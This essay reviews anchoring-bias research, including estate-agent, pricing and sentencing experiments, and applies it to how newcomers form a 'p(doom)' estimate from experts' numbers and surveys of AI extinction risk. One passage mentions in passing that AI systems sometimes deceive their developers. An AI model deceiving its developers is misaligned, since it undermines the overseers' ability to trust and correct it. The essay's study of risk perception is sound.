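A meta-analysis is a poor way to find out why some anchors have more influence than others, because the experiments it compares may differ in several ways at once. Those that pay participants, for example, may also use different questions and different kinds of people. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* addresses this by varying many features of the anchor and the task in a single preregistered project with 1,968 participants.

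More extreme anchors had larger effects, and so did anchors that people considered while another task took up part of their attention (cognitive load). Anchors that were less diagnostic, or less informative about the right answer, had smaller effects. The precision of the anchor made little or no difference, so the two decimal places in Yampolskiy's 99.99% probably don't matter much. People who felt they knew more about a subject changed their estimates less.

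The finding about diagnostic anchors matters most for p(doom), because it suggests that an expert's 10% will have more influence than a 10% from a wheel. *Fooling with facts* (2019) supports this with data from players of Play The Future, an online prediction game. Most of its questions came with factual hints, which served as anchors. For 12 extra questions, the researchers replaced the factual hint with a forecast they had invented and attributed to a member of the game's team. These forecasts had more influence than factual hints of similar size. A forecast by somebody who runs a prediction game is reasonable evidence, but the players learned nothing true from these invented ones.

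The cognitive load result is also relevant because many people listen to podcasts while driving or cooking. If distraction works the same way there, they may be less able to question a number than someone who reads it at a desk. The laboratory setting differs somewhat, because participants under load still had to give an estimate immediately.

Evidence is mixed on whether rewarding accuracy weakens anchoring. In the meta-analysis, experiments that rewarded accuracy tended to find weaker anchoring, but in the metastudy rewards made little or no difference. The metastudy is better evidence on this point because it was designed to isolate causes. Its result also fits an experiment cited by Brewer and colleagues, in which a $50 prize for the most accurate participant failed to remove the effect. The question matters less for newcomers, who get no prize for an accurate p(doom).

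Simmons and colleagues had argued that effort helps when people know which way to adjust. In the metastudy, telling people the direction had little or no effect on average. This makes it less likely that someone who has heard 99% can escape its influence just by realising that the answer must be lower. It doesn't refute Simmons and colleagues, because their claim was about direction and motivation together.

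The metastudy favours adjustment over selective accessibility. It also counts against an "attitudinal" account, which treats an anchor like a persuasive message. If that account were right, the most pessimistic estimates might influence newcomers less than moderate ones, because people usually find outlandish messages less persuasive.

### Whether 99% pulls harder than 10%

Plous describes a 1984 study in which George Quattrone and colleagues tested absurd anchors. They asked whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53, and whether the Beatles had made more or fewer than 100,025 top-ten records. These anchors moved estimates as much as plausible high ones did. The team concluded that the effect grows as the anchor gets further from what people would otherwise have said and then levels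 off, so even more extreme anchors have the same effect.

The metastudy's finding that extreme anchors have larger effects is compatible with a ceiling, provided most of its anchors were below that ceiling. *Anchoring Revisited* also reports larger effects for more extreme anchors. The gap between high-anchor and low-anchor estimates was 1.31 on a standardised scale when the anchors were far from the likely answer, compared with 0.61 when they were closer.

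Other experiments suggest that people at least partly discount extreme numbers. In *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China*, people estimated how common foodborne diseases were. Their average estimate was 19.95% after a high anchor and 9.35% after a low one. The anchoring index, calculated separately for each group, was 0.330 for the high anchor and 0.565 for the low one. The researchers think the high number exceeded what people believed about the disease and so lost credibility.

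An extreme number that a newcomer mostly rejects can still move their estimate more than a moderate number they fully accept. Suppose a newcomer would have said 5% if nobody had given them a number. If they hear 10% and accept it completely, their estimate rises by 5 points. If they hear 99% and move only a tenth of the way towards it, their estimate rises by 9.4 points, to about 14%.

An average like this can hide differences between people. In *Fooling with facts*, most people seemed to find moderately high anchors plausible and moved towards them. As the anchors became more extreme, more people adjusted towards less extreme values while others still moved towards the anchor, so the answers became more varied. A podcast guest who says 99% may similarly persuade some listeners but not others. A guest who says 10% would probably shift estimates less but more uniformly.

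So 99% probably moves estimates more than 10% on average, though by less than its distance would suggest. It is unclear whether 99% lies above Quattrone's ceiling. A temperature of 558 degrees is impossible, whereas serious people sincerely believe in a p(doom) of 99%, and anchors of 90% and 99% clearly raised estimates of nuclear war. But those survey questions didn't attribute the numbers to anyone. A listener who hears 99% from a person can decide that the person is a crank, and may then also discount their arguments.

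### Estate agents and other experts

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested whether professionals resist anchors in their own field. Plous describes how dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, each visited one of two houses for 20 minutes. They received a ten-page packet with the usual information, including the prices of nearby houses that had recently sold. Only the listing price of the house varied between agents. These were the average estimates for a house that an independent appraiser had valued at $135,000:

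| Listing price | Agents' estimate of appraised value | Recommended selling price |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $117,745 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $127,836 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $128,530 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $130,981 |

The estimated value rose by $14,550 between the lowest and highest listing prices, an anchoring index of 0.49 (14,550 / 30,000). Most of the increase came between the two lowest prices. Listing prices above $129,900 hardly raised the estimates further, perhaps because the agents could tell from the other houses in the packet that the price was too high. Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found a higher index of 0.67 for professional agents.

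How much of this is bias is debatable. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, point out that sellers don't choose listing prices at random, so agents' use of them is unsurprising. The same defence applies to a newcomer who moves towards Hubinger's 10%. It would be more convincing if the agents had said they were using the price, but most either didn't notice its influence or didn't want to admit it. Someone who is unaware of relying on a number can't decide how much weight it deserves.

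The evidence on whether knowledge protects people from anchoring looks contradictory. Knowledge reduced anchoring in the metastudy and in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, but made no apparent difference when people estimated the likelihood of nuclear war. *What have I just done?* cites a study in which knowing about German cars didn't reduce anchoring in estimates of their prices.

Knowledge may protect people from anchoring mainly when it includes the answer. Someone who remembers how many countries belong to the United Nations doesn't need an anchor. Nobody can remember the probability of an AI catastrophe, so expertise in AI may offer less protection than expertise in geography. *Perceptual anchoring effects* supports this idea with an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of an image had a certain feature. Anchors influenced their answers far less than the true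 percentage did, and had the most influence when the true percentage was around 50% and therefore hard to judge.

Psychologists are not yet good at measuring how easily a particular person is anchored. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* reports that most tests of individual susceptibility have very low reliability, which may be why studies linking susceptibility to intelligence or personality contradict one another. Newcomers therefore have little basis for believing that they are hard to influence.

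### Hearing a number without a question

Most anchoring experiments ask people whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor, which forces them to treat the anchor as a possible answer. A podcast listener who hears "I'd say 10%" doesn't have to make that comparison before the conversation moves on.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether a number can anchor an estimate when people aren't first asked to compare it with the quantity they are estimating. Students drew a supposedly random number from a bag, but the number was always 1,930. Some compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with the number of doctors in the local phone book. All of them then estimated the number of countries. From five studies, the researchers concluded that an irrelevant number could influence an estimate without any comparison, as long as people paid enough attention to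 it.

Later evidence offers less support for this idea. The meta-analysis found weak effects, or none, for numbers that people merely happened to see. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on the Replicability Index blog, reaches a similar conclusion and cites a published meta-analysis and new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues that agree. Seeing "10%" in a headline about interest rates should therefore have little effect on someone's p(doom).

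A p(doom) in a podcast is different because it answers the exact question the listener may later consider. According to Wilson and colleagues, people will consider a number as a possible answer if somebody asks them to or if the number seems informative. For example, nobody asked the estate agents whether the house was worth more or less than the listing price, but their estimates still followed it. Listeners may also ask themselves whether the chance of human extinction can really be as high as 10%.

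The number will usually come with arguments too. Quattrone's team found that randomly assigned essays for or against the SALT II arms control treaty changed readers' opinions of it. Plous counts this as anchoring, but most people would call it persuasion. After an hour-long interview with a pessimist, it would be hard to tell how much of a listener's estimate came from the number and how much from the rest of the interview. The listener may also not have to state a p(doom) until weeks later, whereas the patients, doctors and survey respondents gave their estimates immediately after considering the anchor.

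## Experiments on whether a first number lasts

A newcomer may form their own p(doom) weeks after hearing their first one, and may have heard several others by then. Only a few experiments have tested how long an anchoring effect lasts. Others have tested the effect of a second number, but usually in a single sitting.

### Random prices eight weeks later

In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* (2019), Yoon and Fong asked people whether they would buy six products at a random price between $0 and $99. The products in Study 1 included a cordless mouse, an art book and a restaurant dinner, with real prices from $30 to $100. Participants also stated the most they would pay for each product, and repeated this in later sessions without being shown the random price again.

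Some of the sales were real, to encourage honest answers. For a few participants, the researchers drew a new random price and sold them a product at that price if it was below their stated maximum. Someone who overstated their maximum could pay more than they thought the product was worth, and someone who understated it could miss a bargain.

The researchers measured anchoring as a slope, which is the amount each extra dollar in the first random price added to what people would pay. A slope of 0.24 means each extra dollar added 24 cents.

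| Study | People who came back | Slope at once | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 150 students | 0.24 | 0.12 after four or eight weeks |
| Study 2 | 628 people online | 0.31 | 0.12 after one week |
| Study 3 | 362 people online | 0.33 | 0.14 after one week |

In each study, about half of the effect or slightly less remained at the end. In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned students to return after four or eight weeks, and the slope was about the same for both groups. Most of the drop came in the first week, and there was no clear decline after that. In a smaller pilot study, 55 students still showed an effect two to five months later, although the anchor had initially influenced these volunteers slightly more than the others.

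The lasting effect of the random price does not seem to depend on people remembering it and using it again. At the end of Study 1, 41 students recalled the price correctly and 105 did not, and the lasting effect did not clearly differ between them. In Study 2, some people saw the same random price for all six products and others saw six different prices. Those who saw six remembered them less well, but the prices influenced both groups about equally a week later. Memory could still matter in less obvious ways. In Bahník's experiment with 13 objects, anchors had more influence on objects near the beginning or end of the list than on those in the middle, and people also tend to remember items near the beginning or end of a list better.

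An anchor's effect might also last because people want to be consistent with their earlier answers. To test this, Yoon and Fong had half of the participants in Study 2 say whether they would buy at the random price, but not state the most they would pay until a week later. The anchor influenced these participants about as much as those who had stated a maximum at the start. The effect also didn't shrink over the following week. So a newcomer who hears a p(doom) and forms no estimate at the time might still give a different answer later because of it. However, everyone in the experiment had to decide whether the random price was acceptable, and podcast listeners don't have to judge the number they hear.

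Insufficient adjustment and scale distortion both predict shorter-lived effects than these results show, although scale distortion could explain the part that disappeared in the first week. Yoon and Fong think selective accessibility better explains the part that lasted, because people may remember the reasons they thought of when they considered the price.

### High prices faded more

Study 3 included a group that never saw a random price, so Yoon and Fong could test high and low anchors separately. They called a price low if it was below the 25th percentile of what this no-anchor group would pay for that product, and high if it was above the 75th. The table shows how far each group's average was from the no-anchor group's.

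| Random price | Difference at once | Difference a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −$18.47 | −$13.30 |
| Middle | −$6.50 | −$6.95 |
| High | +$5.27 | −$0.31 |

After a week, people who had seen a high price would pay about the same as people who had seen none, while those who had seen a low price would still pay $13 less. The decline in the high price's effect was statistically significant, but the margin of error for that group was about $5 either way, so the study can't rule out a small lasting effect.

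If p(doom) worked the same way, a first number of 95% would lose much of its influence within a week, while a superforecaster's 0.4% would keep most of its influence. That would reassure people who worry mainly about newcomers hearing from extreme pessimists, but it would be less reassuring to those who think the risk is high and that a very low first number may stop newcomers from taking it seriously.

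The asymmetry may not carry over to p(doom). Yoon and Fong think people who saw a high price were more likely to see their answers as mistakes and correct them. Shoppers can draw on years of experience with prices when they reconsider. Newcomers have no such experience with p(doom), so there may be nothing to prompt them to revise a high estimate. The risk of actually overpaying doesn't seem to explain the correction, because the overall effect faded by a similar amount when all the purchases were hypothetical.

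It is also unclear which p(doom) figures would count as high. In the experiment, a high price was one most people would not have paid anyway. By that standard, 95% is certainly high, but 10% might be high for someone who would otherwise have said 1% and low for someone who would have said 30%.

### How much people thought about the number

Psychologists have also tested whether anchoring lasts by using general knowledge questions, which have correct answers, whereas prices are partly a matter of taste. Two sets of experiments seem to disagree. *The durability of anchoring effects* (Mussweiler, 2001) found that anchoring was as strong after a week as it was immediately. *Elaboration and consequences of anchored estimates* (Blankenship, Wegener and colleagues, 2008) found that anchoring faded over time, and that how much it faded depended on how much people had thought about the anchor.

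Blankenship and colleagues ran four studies in which they gave some participants a second mental task at the same time. Anchoring occurred with or without this distraction, but undistracted participants used more of their background knowledge, and the anchor influenced them for longer. According to Yoon and Fong, the effect did not last a week among the distracted participants. If Mussweiler's participants were able to concentrate, the two sets of results may not conflict much.

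The metastudy of anchoring described earlier found that distraction makes the immediate effect larger. Together, these results suggest that somebody who hears "95%" while driving may move further towards it at first than somebody who stops to ask whether it could really be that high, but the effect may fade sooner. The person who stops to ask may still be influenced weeks later. This is a guess, because the studies used different tasks and no experiment has tested this combination on p(doom).

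Blankenship and colleagues also found that anchored estimates were harder for other people to change when people had thought more about them. If this applies to p(doom), the newcomers who took their first number most seriously may be the least willing to revise it when they hear what other experts think. Resisting persuasion can be reasonable for someone who has considered the evidence carefully, but the people in these experiments were defending estimates that the experimenters had moved with an anchor.

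Mussweiler and colleagues think the persistence over a week also shows that anchoring isn't just the result of having a number in mind. People see arbitrary numbers all day, when they pay a bill or call a friend, and these should wipe out the effect if any number could replace the anchor. But a phone number is not a competing answer to the experiment's question, and, as Bahník points out, Mussweiler did not show participants other anchors during the week. A newcomer who hears 95% and then 5% has two answers to the same question, so an anchor's lasting through a week of phone calls and bills may be weak evidence that it would last through a week of AI news.

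A small student study used a subject closer to AI risk. In *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, Killingsworth and Izbiky showed 176 people a table of melting rates for six Austrian glaciers, after moving the real figures up or down by three standard deviations. Some participants saw the average, while others had to calculate it, which should have made them process it more deeply. All participants then said what average they would have estimated. Their answers averaged 29.2 after the high figures and 9.1 after the low ones.

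Neither the calculation nor a delay made a significant difference, but the delay was only a three-minute comedy video. Killingsworth and Izbiky estimated they would have needed 1,844 participants to reliably detect a delay effect as small as the one they observed. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about what happens over days or weeks. The size of the immediate effect is unsurprising, since participants had no reason to doubt the figures and could sensibly learn from them.

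### What the decay would mean for p(doom)

Suppose the slopes from Study 1 applied to probabilities, so that each extra percentage point in the first number added 0.24 points to a newcomer's estimate at once and 0.12 points four to eight weeks later. The gap between newcomers who first heard 95% and those who first heard 5% would be:

At once: 0.24 × (95 − 5) ≈ 22 points

Weeks later: 0.12 × (95 − 5) ≈ 11 points

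An 11-point gap is large for a quantity that the median AI researcher puts at 5%. It could separate a newcomer who says 4% from one who says 15%. But newcomers who first heard 10% would end up only about half a point above those who first heard 5%. The later slope is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.04 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.20. Even if anchoring affected probabilities exactly as it affects prices, the gap weeks later could be anywhere from 4 to 18 points.

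Estimates of p(doom) probably don't behave exactly like prices. The random prices were in roughly the same range as the real ones, whereas most people's p(doom) is probably much closer to 5% than to 95%. In the pilot study, the effect weakened as prices became more extreme. This and the fading of high prices in Study 3 suggest that the calculation exaggerates the lasting influence of hearing 95% first.

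A newcomer who remembers that a leading researcher said 10% has a reason to keep using that number, unlike a shopper who remembers a random price. The evidence on how long other people's opinions influence us is contradictory. Yoon and Fong cite a study by Huang, Kendrick and Yu in which people's conformity to others' opinions lasted no more than three days, and one by Izuma and Adolphs in which a peer group's decisions still affected people's preferences four months later.

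Bahník raises another possible difference. People may have no fixed idea of what a humidifier is worth to them until somebody asks, so they may form a value then and recall it later. By contrast, they can decide whether a building is taller than 100 metres without estimating its height. If hearing a p(doom) is more like comparing heights, a newcomer may have no estimate of their own to recall later. But the effect can last without one. In the earlier recession experiment, random numbers still influenced people's probability estimates about nine days later.

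The biggest omission in Yoon and Fong's experiments is later exposure to other numbers. Participants did not hear experts argue over the value of a cordless mouse in the weeks that followed. The 11 points therefore apply to newcomers who hear one p(doom) and then lose interest in the subject.

### When a second number disagrees

Courts are a useful place to study this because judges usually hear two conflicting numbers. In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) gave 475 German law students the file of a manslaughter case and asked them to choose a prison sentence. About half of the students read the prosecution's demand first, and the others first read the defence's, which was shorter.

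| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 89.5 months | 87.9 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 102.9 months | 102.6 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 84.7 months | 85.8 months |

Each extra month in the prosecution's demand added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's added about 0.37. The order of the demands made little difference. Reading the prosecution's demand first changed the average sentence by less than two months in every version, even when the demands were more than ten years apart.

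The averages don't show how much the students differed. When the prosecution demanded 105 months and the defence 75, the standard deviation of the students' sentences was 14 months with the prosecution first and 21 with the defence first. When the demands were 153 and 27 months, which have the same midpoint, the standard deviations were 31 and 28 months. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. If every student had started from the midpoint, widening the gap should not have spread their answers so much.

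An audience that hears one expert say 95% and another say 0.4% might divide in the same way. A survey that reported only the average could hide this split, because the average might look like a sensible compromise even if few people held that view.

The students read both demands in one sitting and could turn back to check them. They also knew that prosecutors ask for more and defence lawyers for less, so they had good reason to wait for the other side. A newcomer who hears 95% in September and 0.4% in November has had two months to get used to the first number and may not have known that a second was coming. The lack of an order effect is therefore good evidence about debates where people hear both sides together, but weaker evidence about what happens when they hear them months apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus also mention an unpublished experiment in which sentences were higher when the prosecution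 went first.

Imhoff and Nickolaus believed that nobody had tested two anchors received one after the other, although Whyte and Sebenius (1997) had already studied multiple anchors in *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*. Most other work on sequences uses numbers that participants produce themselves. In *Anchoring in sequential judgments*, for example, Mochon and Frederick (2013) asked people to estimate one quantity and then another on the same scale. Two low estimates in a row lowered the next one more than a single low estimate did. If other people's numbers have the same effect, hearing two pessimists would pull a newcomer further than hearing one, which is reasonable if the pessimists reached their views independently.

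Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, tested how people make estimates when the two numbers would bias them in opposite directions. In one task, people estimated the weights of a fox and an elephant, in either order, and then the weight of a donkey. Across 21 scales of this kind, the second estimate seemed to have slightly more influence than the first, but the difference was not statistically significant. An opposite second estimate clearly weakened the effect of the first.

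The first estimate also affected the second. People thought a fox was heavier if they had just estimated the weight of an elephant. So an early number might influence a newcomer indirectly, by changing how they interpret later ones. Yoon and Fong describe an experiment by Adaval and Monroe in which a product still seemed cheaper 48 hours later to people who had seen it among expensive products than to people who had seen it among cheap ones. Similarly, Hubinger's 10% might sound alarming to somebody who heard 0.4% two days earlier.

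A second number may do more to correct an extreme first number than a moderate one. *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment* reports three controlled experiments in which people saw either one number or two. With a single number, more extreme anchors led to more extreme estimates, as usual. When people also saw a moderate second number, they relied on it more if the first was extreme, so an extreme first number led to less extreme estimates than a moderate one did. A newcomer who hears 99% and then 5% might therefore end up with a lower p(doom) than one who hears 20% and then 5%. The earlier calculation gave half the weight to the first number, 95%, however implausible it looked beside the others. These experiments suggest that people would often discount it.

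The last number can also have more influence for reasons that have little to do with anchoring. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* tested whether academics and undergraduates give too much weight to a small early experiment when a larger one contradicts it. They gave more weight to whichever result came last, because a failed replication reduced their trust in an effect more than a failed original experiment did. People may likewise treat a later p(doom) as a correction of an earlier one, even if whoever gave it had never heard of the earlier estimate.

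### When the first or last number wins

The opposite of primacy is recency, in which the latest information has extra influence. In *Order effects in belief updating* (1992), which Imhoff and Nickolaus cite, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model of when each occurs. In their belief-adjustment model, people start from their current belief and revise it as new information arrives:

new belief = current belief + w × (x − R)

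Here x is how the person evaluates the new information, R is what they compare it with, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. When the new information is itself an estimate, R is the person's current belief. Suppose w is 0.25. A newcomer at 50% who hears 10% moves down to 40%, because 50 + 0.25 × (10 − 50) = 40. A newcomer at 5% who hears 10% moves up to about 6%.

People treat an argument, unlike a number, as counting for or against a claim, so R is zero and x is positive or negative. The discovery that AI systems sometimes deceive their developers should therefore raise both newcomers' estimates, whereas hearing 10% raises one and lowers the other. Experts usually give a number and arguments together, so a newcomer at 50% who hears a worried expert explain why they say 10% may feel pulled up by the arguments and down by the number.

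The effect of order depends on how the weight changes from one number to the next. The table applies the rule to 95%, 10%, 5% and 0.4%, assuming newcomers adopt the first number completely and then revise it three times.

| Weights on the second, third and fourth numbers | Final estimate, starting with 95% | Final estimate, starting with 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 15% | 51% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 28% | 28% |
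| 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 | 55% | 14% |

The second column runs from the highest number to the lowest, and the third runs in the opposite order. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the final estimate is the plain average of the four numbers, so order makes no difference. A newcomer who always moves halfway to the latest number ends up closer to whatever they heard last. With the smallest weights, the first number has the most influence. So people who always start from their current belief can show primacy, recency or neither. To avoid order effects, they need to become less responsive at the right rate as they hear more numbers.

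Hogarth and Einhorn added that the weight depends on the current belief. Evidence that lowers a belief has more effect when the belief is strong, and evidence that raises it has more effect when it is weak:

w = α × current belief, if the new information lowers it

w = β × (1 − current belief), if the new information raises it

The constants α and β describe how sensitive a person is to evidence against and for the claim. A lower number gets a weight of 0.95α from somebody at 95% and 0.10α from somebody at 10%. A newcomer who starts with a very high p(doom) should therefore be easy to bring down, at least at first. This part of the model favours recency when people hear conflicting information and update after each piece.

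The model predicts something different for people who wait until the end to make an estimate. If they hear only a few simple items, they tend to start from the first and adjust once for all the others, which favours primacy. If the information is complicated, they are more likely to update as they go, which favours recency. Over a long series, they become less sensitive to each new item, so early information gains influence.

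The students in Imhoff and Nickolaus's study showed neither primacy nor recency, perhaps because they could look at both demands again before deciding. They gave one answer at the end, which should favour primacy if they treated the demands as simple numbers, or recency if the complicated case made them update as they read.

Under the model, a newcomer's estimate depends partly on when they are asked for it. Someone who reads four bare percentages in a news article and is then asked for an estimate should be influenced most by the first, while someone who listens to four long interviews and reconsiders after each one should be influenced most by the last. Somebody who has followed the argument for months may barely respond to another expert's number, even if it is the first one that comes with good evidence.

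## Survey experiments on AI extinction estimates

The experiments described so far mostly used prices, prison sentences and general knowledge. Surveys that vary how they ask about AI extinction are rarer, but one changed people's answers far more than any of those anchors did. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3%. In episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalls wondering whether the team could have skipped the experts and asked random people on the internet.

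The institute then went back to the same people and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), before asking them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| How people answered | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 |
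|---|---|---|
| As a percentage | 2% | 5% |
| As "1 in X", after ten examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million |
| Size of the drop | 600,000 times | 750,000 times |

According to the second set of answers, AI is a third as likely to wipe out humanity as a given newborn is to become president.

The median AI estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. This is a drop of only about 2 percentage points, but with 8 billion people at risk, it lowers expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. Anyone using these two estimates to decide how much to spend on prevention would reach very different answers. In log-odds, the median fell by about 13, from −3.9 to −17.2, which is more than the 8.5 between 95% and 0.4%, the highest and lowest numbers in the earlier calculations.

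### Format, examples or both

The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't separate their effects. Readers argued about this in the comments on its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One thought the format alone could explain a lot. People mostly see percentages between about 5 and 95, as in election forecasts, and mostly see odds for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery. So someone who thinks AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might say 1% on one scale and one in a million on the other.

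Another reader suspected that the examples had caused the drop in estimates. A fair test would show one group rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The first group should give tiny estimates in percentages if the examples caused the drop, and the second should give tiny estimates in odds if the format did.

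The participants were also answering for the second time. Someone who said 2% and then gets a list of rare events from the researchers may take it as a hint that 2% was too high.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Some participants may therefore have written a large X to express a large risk, although the examples should have helped them avoid this.

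In a follow-up, the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest remaining number. Karger isn't sure why. They may be bad at judging small probabilities, or they may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers depend more on the options listed than on how large they think the risk from AI is.

Karger thinks people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. To show how hard such numbers are to interpret, Karger describes an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan wanted to be optimistic about AI extinction, but when the interviewer asked whether that meant a zero chance, she said it was maybe 15%. A newcomer who heard this optimistic estimate first would have started with a higher number than the 10% in Hubinger's warning.

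### Whether experts would shift as much

If experts' estimates are this sensitive, the tournament's medians may not mean much either. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

The reader who blamed the format agreed, but replied that a drop much smaller than nearly six orders of magnitude could still be large. As a hypothetical example, suppose superforecasters' estimates fell by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, so the well-known disagreement between the two groups would almost disappear. The expected difference between experts and the public therefore isn't reassuring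 by itself.

The institute had not tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited the result as proof that wording can bias answers enormously. One of the researchers behind the panel replied that this was mainly a problem of measuring low probabilities, as distinct from ordinary framing, where a question's phrasing affects the answer, and that the panel would test both.

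A better question could recover newcomers' beliefs if those beliefs are stable and they just have no good way to express them as a number, but not if the question itself creates the beliefs. The survey results are consistent with both possibilities.

Surveys of AI researchers have varied the wording of extinction questions but not their format. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which gave each researcher one of three extinction questions at random. One covered future AI advances in general, another specified that humans had failed to control advanced AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. Depending on the question, 41.2% to 51.4% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the three medians were all 5% or 10%, and she considers the result robust.

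The 5% median is robust to those changes in wording. But all three questions asked for a probability rather than odds, so people who say 5% when they mean 0.01% could have done so every time. Grace also reports that researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that a worried minority didn't produce the headline figure. It could also mean that many people say 5% when they haven't thought much about a risk and want to call it small.

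Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his argument that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Any survey on p(doom) could have this effect, because people have to consider the possibility before they can estimate its probability.

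### How little arguments moved people

AI Impacts also tested whether arguments change the public's estimates. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes the four polls, which covered about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate. Ten of the arguments came from Grace and Young's (2024) *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, and the other was a control.

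Before reading anything, AI Impacts' participants gave a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Both are much higher than the 2% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but the questions differ a lot. AI Impacts asked people to assume that very advanced AI arrives, set no deadline, and counted disempowerment as well as extinction.

How people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Nathan Young, who ran the polls with Grace, thinks this was because two of the buttons were for "below 1%" and "1% to 5%", which made low answers seem more acceptable. The buttons contained no information about AI, so their effect is closer to anchoring than to learning.

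In the main poll, estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points after an argument. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Some of the changes may be accidental, because people who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, and it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. One participant in the polls rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

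The control argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments, but third from the top for being compelling. In the LessWrong discussion of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, a reader defended the participants on the grounds that it is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, and that the poll hadn't asked whether it was a compelling argument for doom. That would explain the ratings, but it would also make them weak evidence of how well each argument supported its conclusion.

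Counterarguments seemed to matter more. Of the 40 people who saw versions of the poll with objections listed under each argument, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Estimates rose overall in the second and fourth polls, which left the objections out. The size of the difference is very uncertain because the first group was so small. The objections also came last, so their influence may partly have been a recency effect.

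### The argument that cited 5%

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people often use it in public to justify concern about AI. The argument was that experts put substantial credence, such as 5%, on human extinction. A reader of the AI Impacts post guessed that participants had moved towards the 5%. Since the median participant started at 11%, most would have had to lower their estimates to do so.

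A simple calculation shows that even a weak pull could have done this. Suppose everyone moved a tenth of the way towards 5%. Someone at 1% would go up by 0.4 points, and someone at 50% would go down by 4.5. With a starting mean of 24%, the average change would be:

0.1 × (5 − 24) = −1.9 points

This would more than cancel the average rise of 1.3 points, so the argument could have come last even if people found it as persuasive as the others.

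The published results fit this explanation but don't confirm it. If it is right, people should have moved towards 5% whether they started above or below it. But random error in the answers could produce a similar pattern even if the number had no effect, because people whose first answer was unusually high or low tend to give a less extreme one the second time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether people who read the expert argument moved towards 5% more than people who read other arguments did.

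AI Impacts made its data public, so anyone can check this, but the sample may be too small to settle it. If the main poll divided people evenly between the eleven arguments, about 45 read the one about experts. If 35% of them changed their answer, as in the poll as a whole, that argument's ranking depends on about 16 people. It could have come last by chance.

Moving towards 5% could be reasonable, since an expert estimate is evidence. The reader who proposed the explanation also suspected that many people had initially overstated their p(doom), because the world would look different if the typical person really expected a 1 in 9 chance of extinction. In that case, seeing the 5% figure may have helped them give a number closer to what they believed. But people often live with serious risks without doing much about them, so calm behaviour is weak evidence about their beliefs.

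The argument may also have failed for reasons unrelated to anchoring. Another reader of AI Impacts pointed out that 5% supports the claim that a catastrophe is possible, but not that it is likely. People wondering whether it was likely could have found the number reassuring. The argument also includes no account of how a catastrophe would happen. The arguments that most raised estimates described ordinary human processes getting out of control, which may be easier to imagine.

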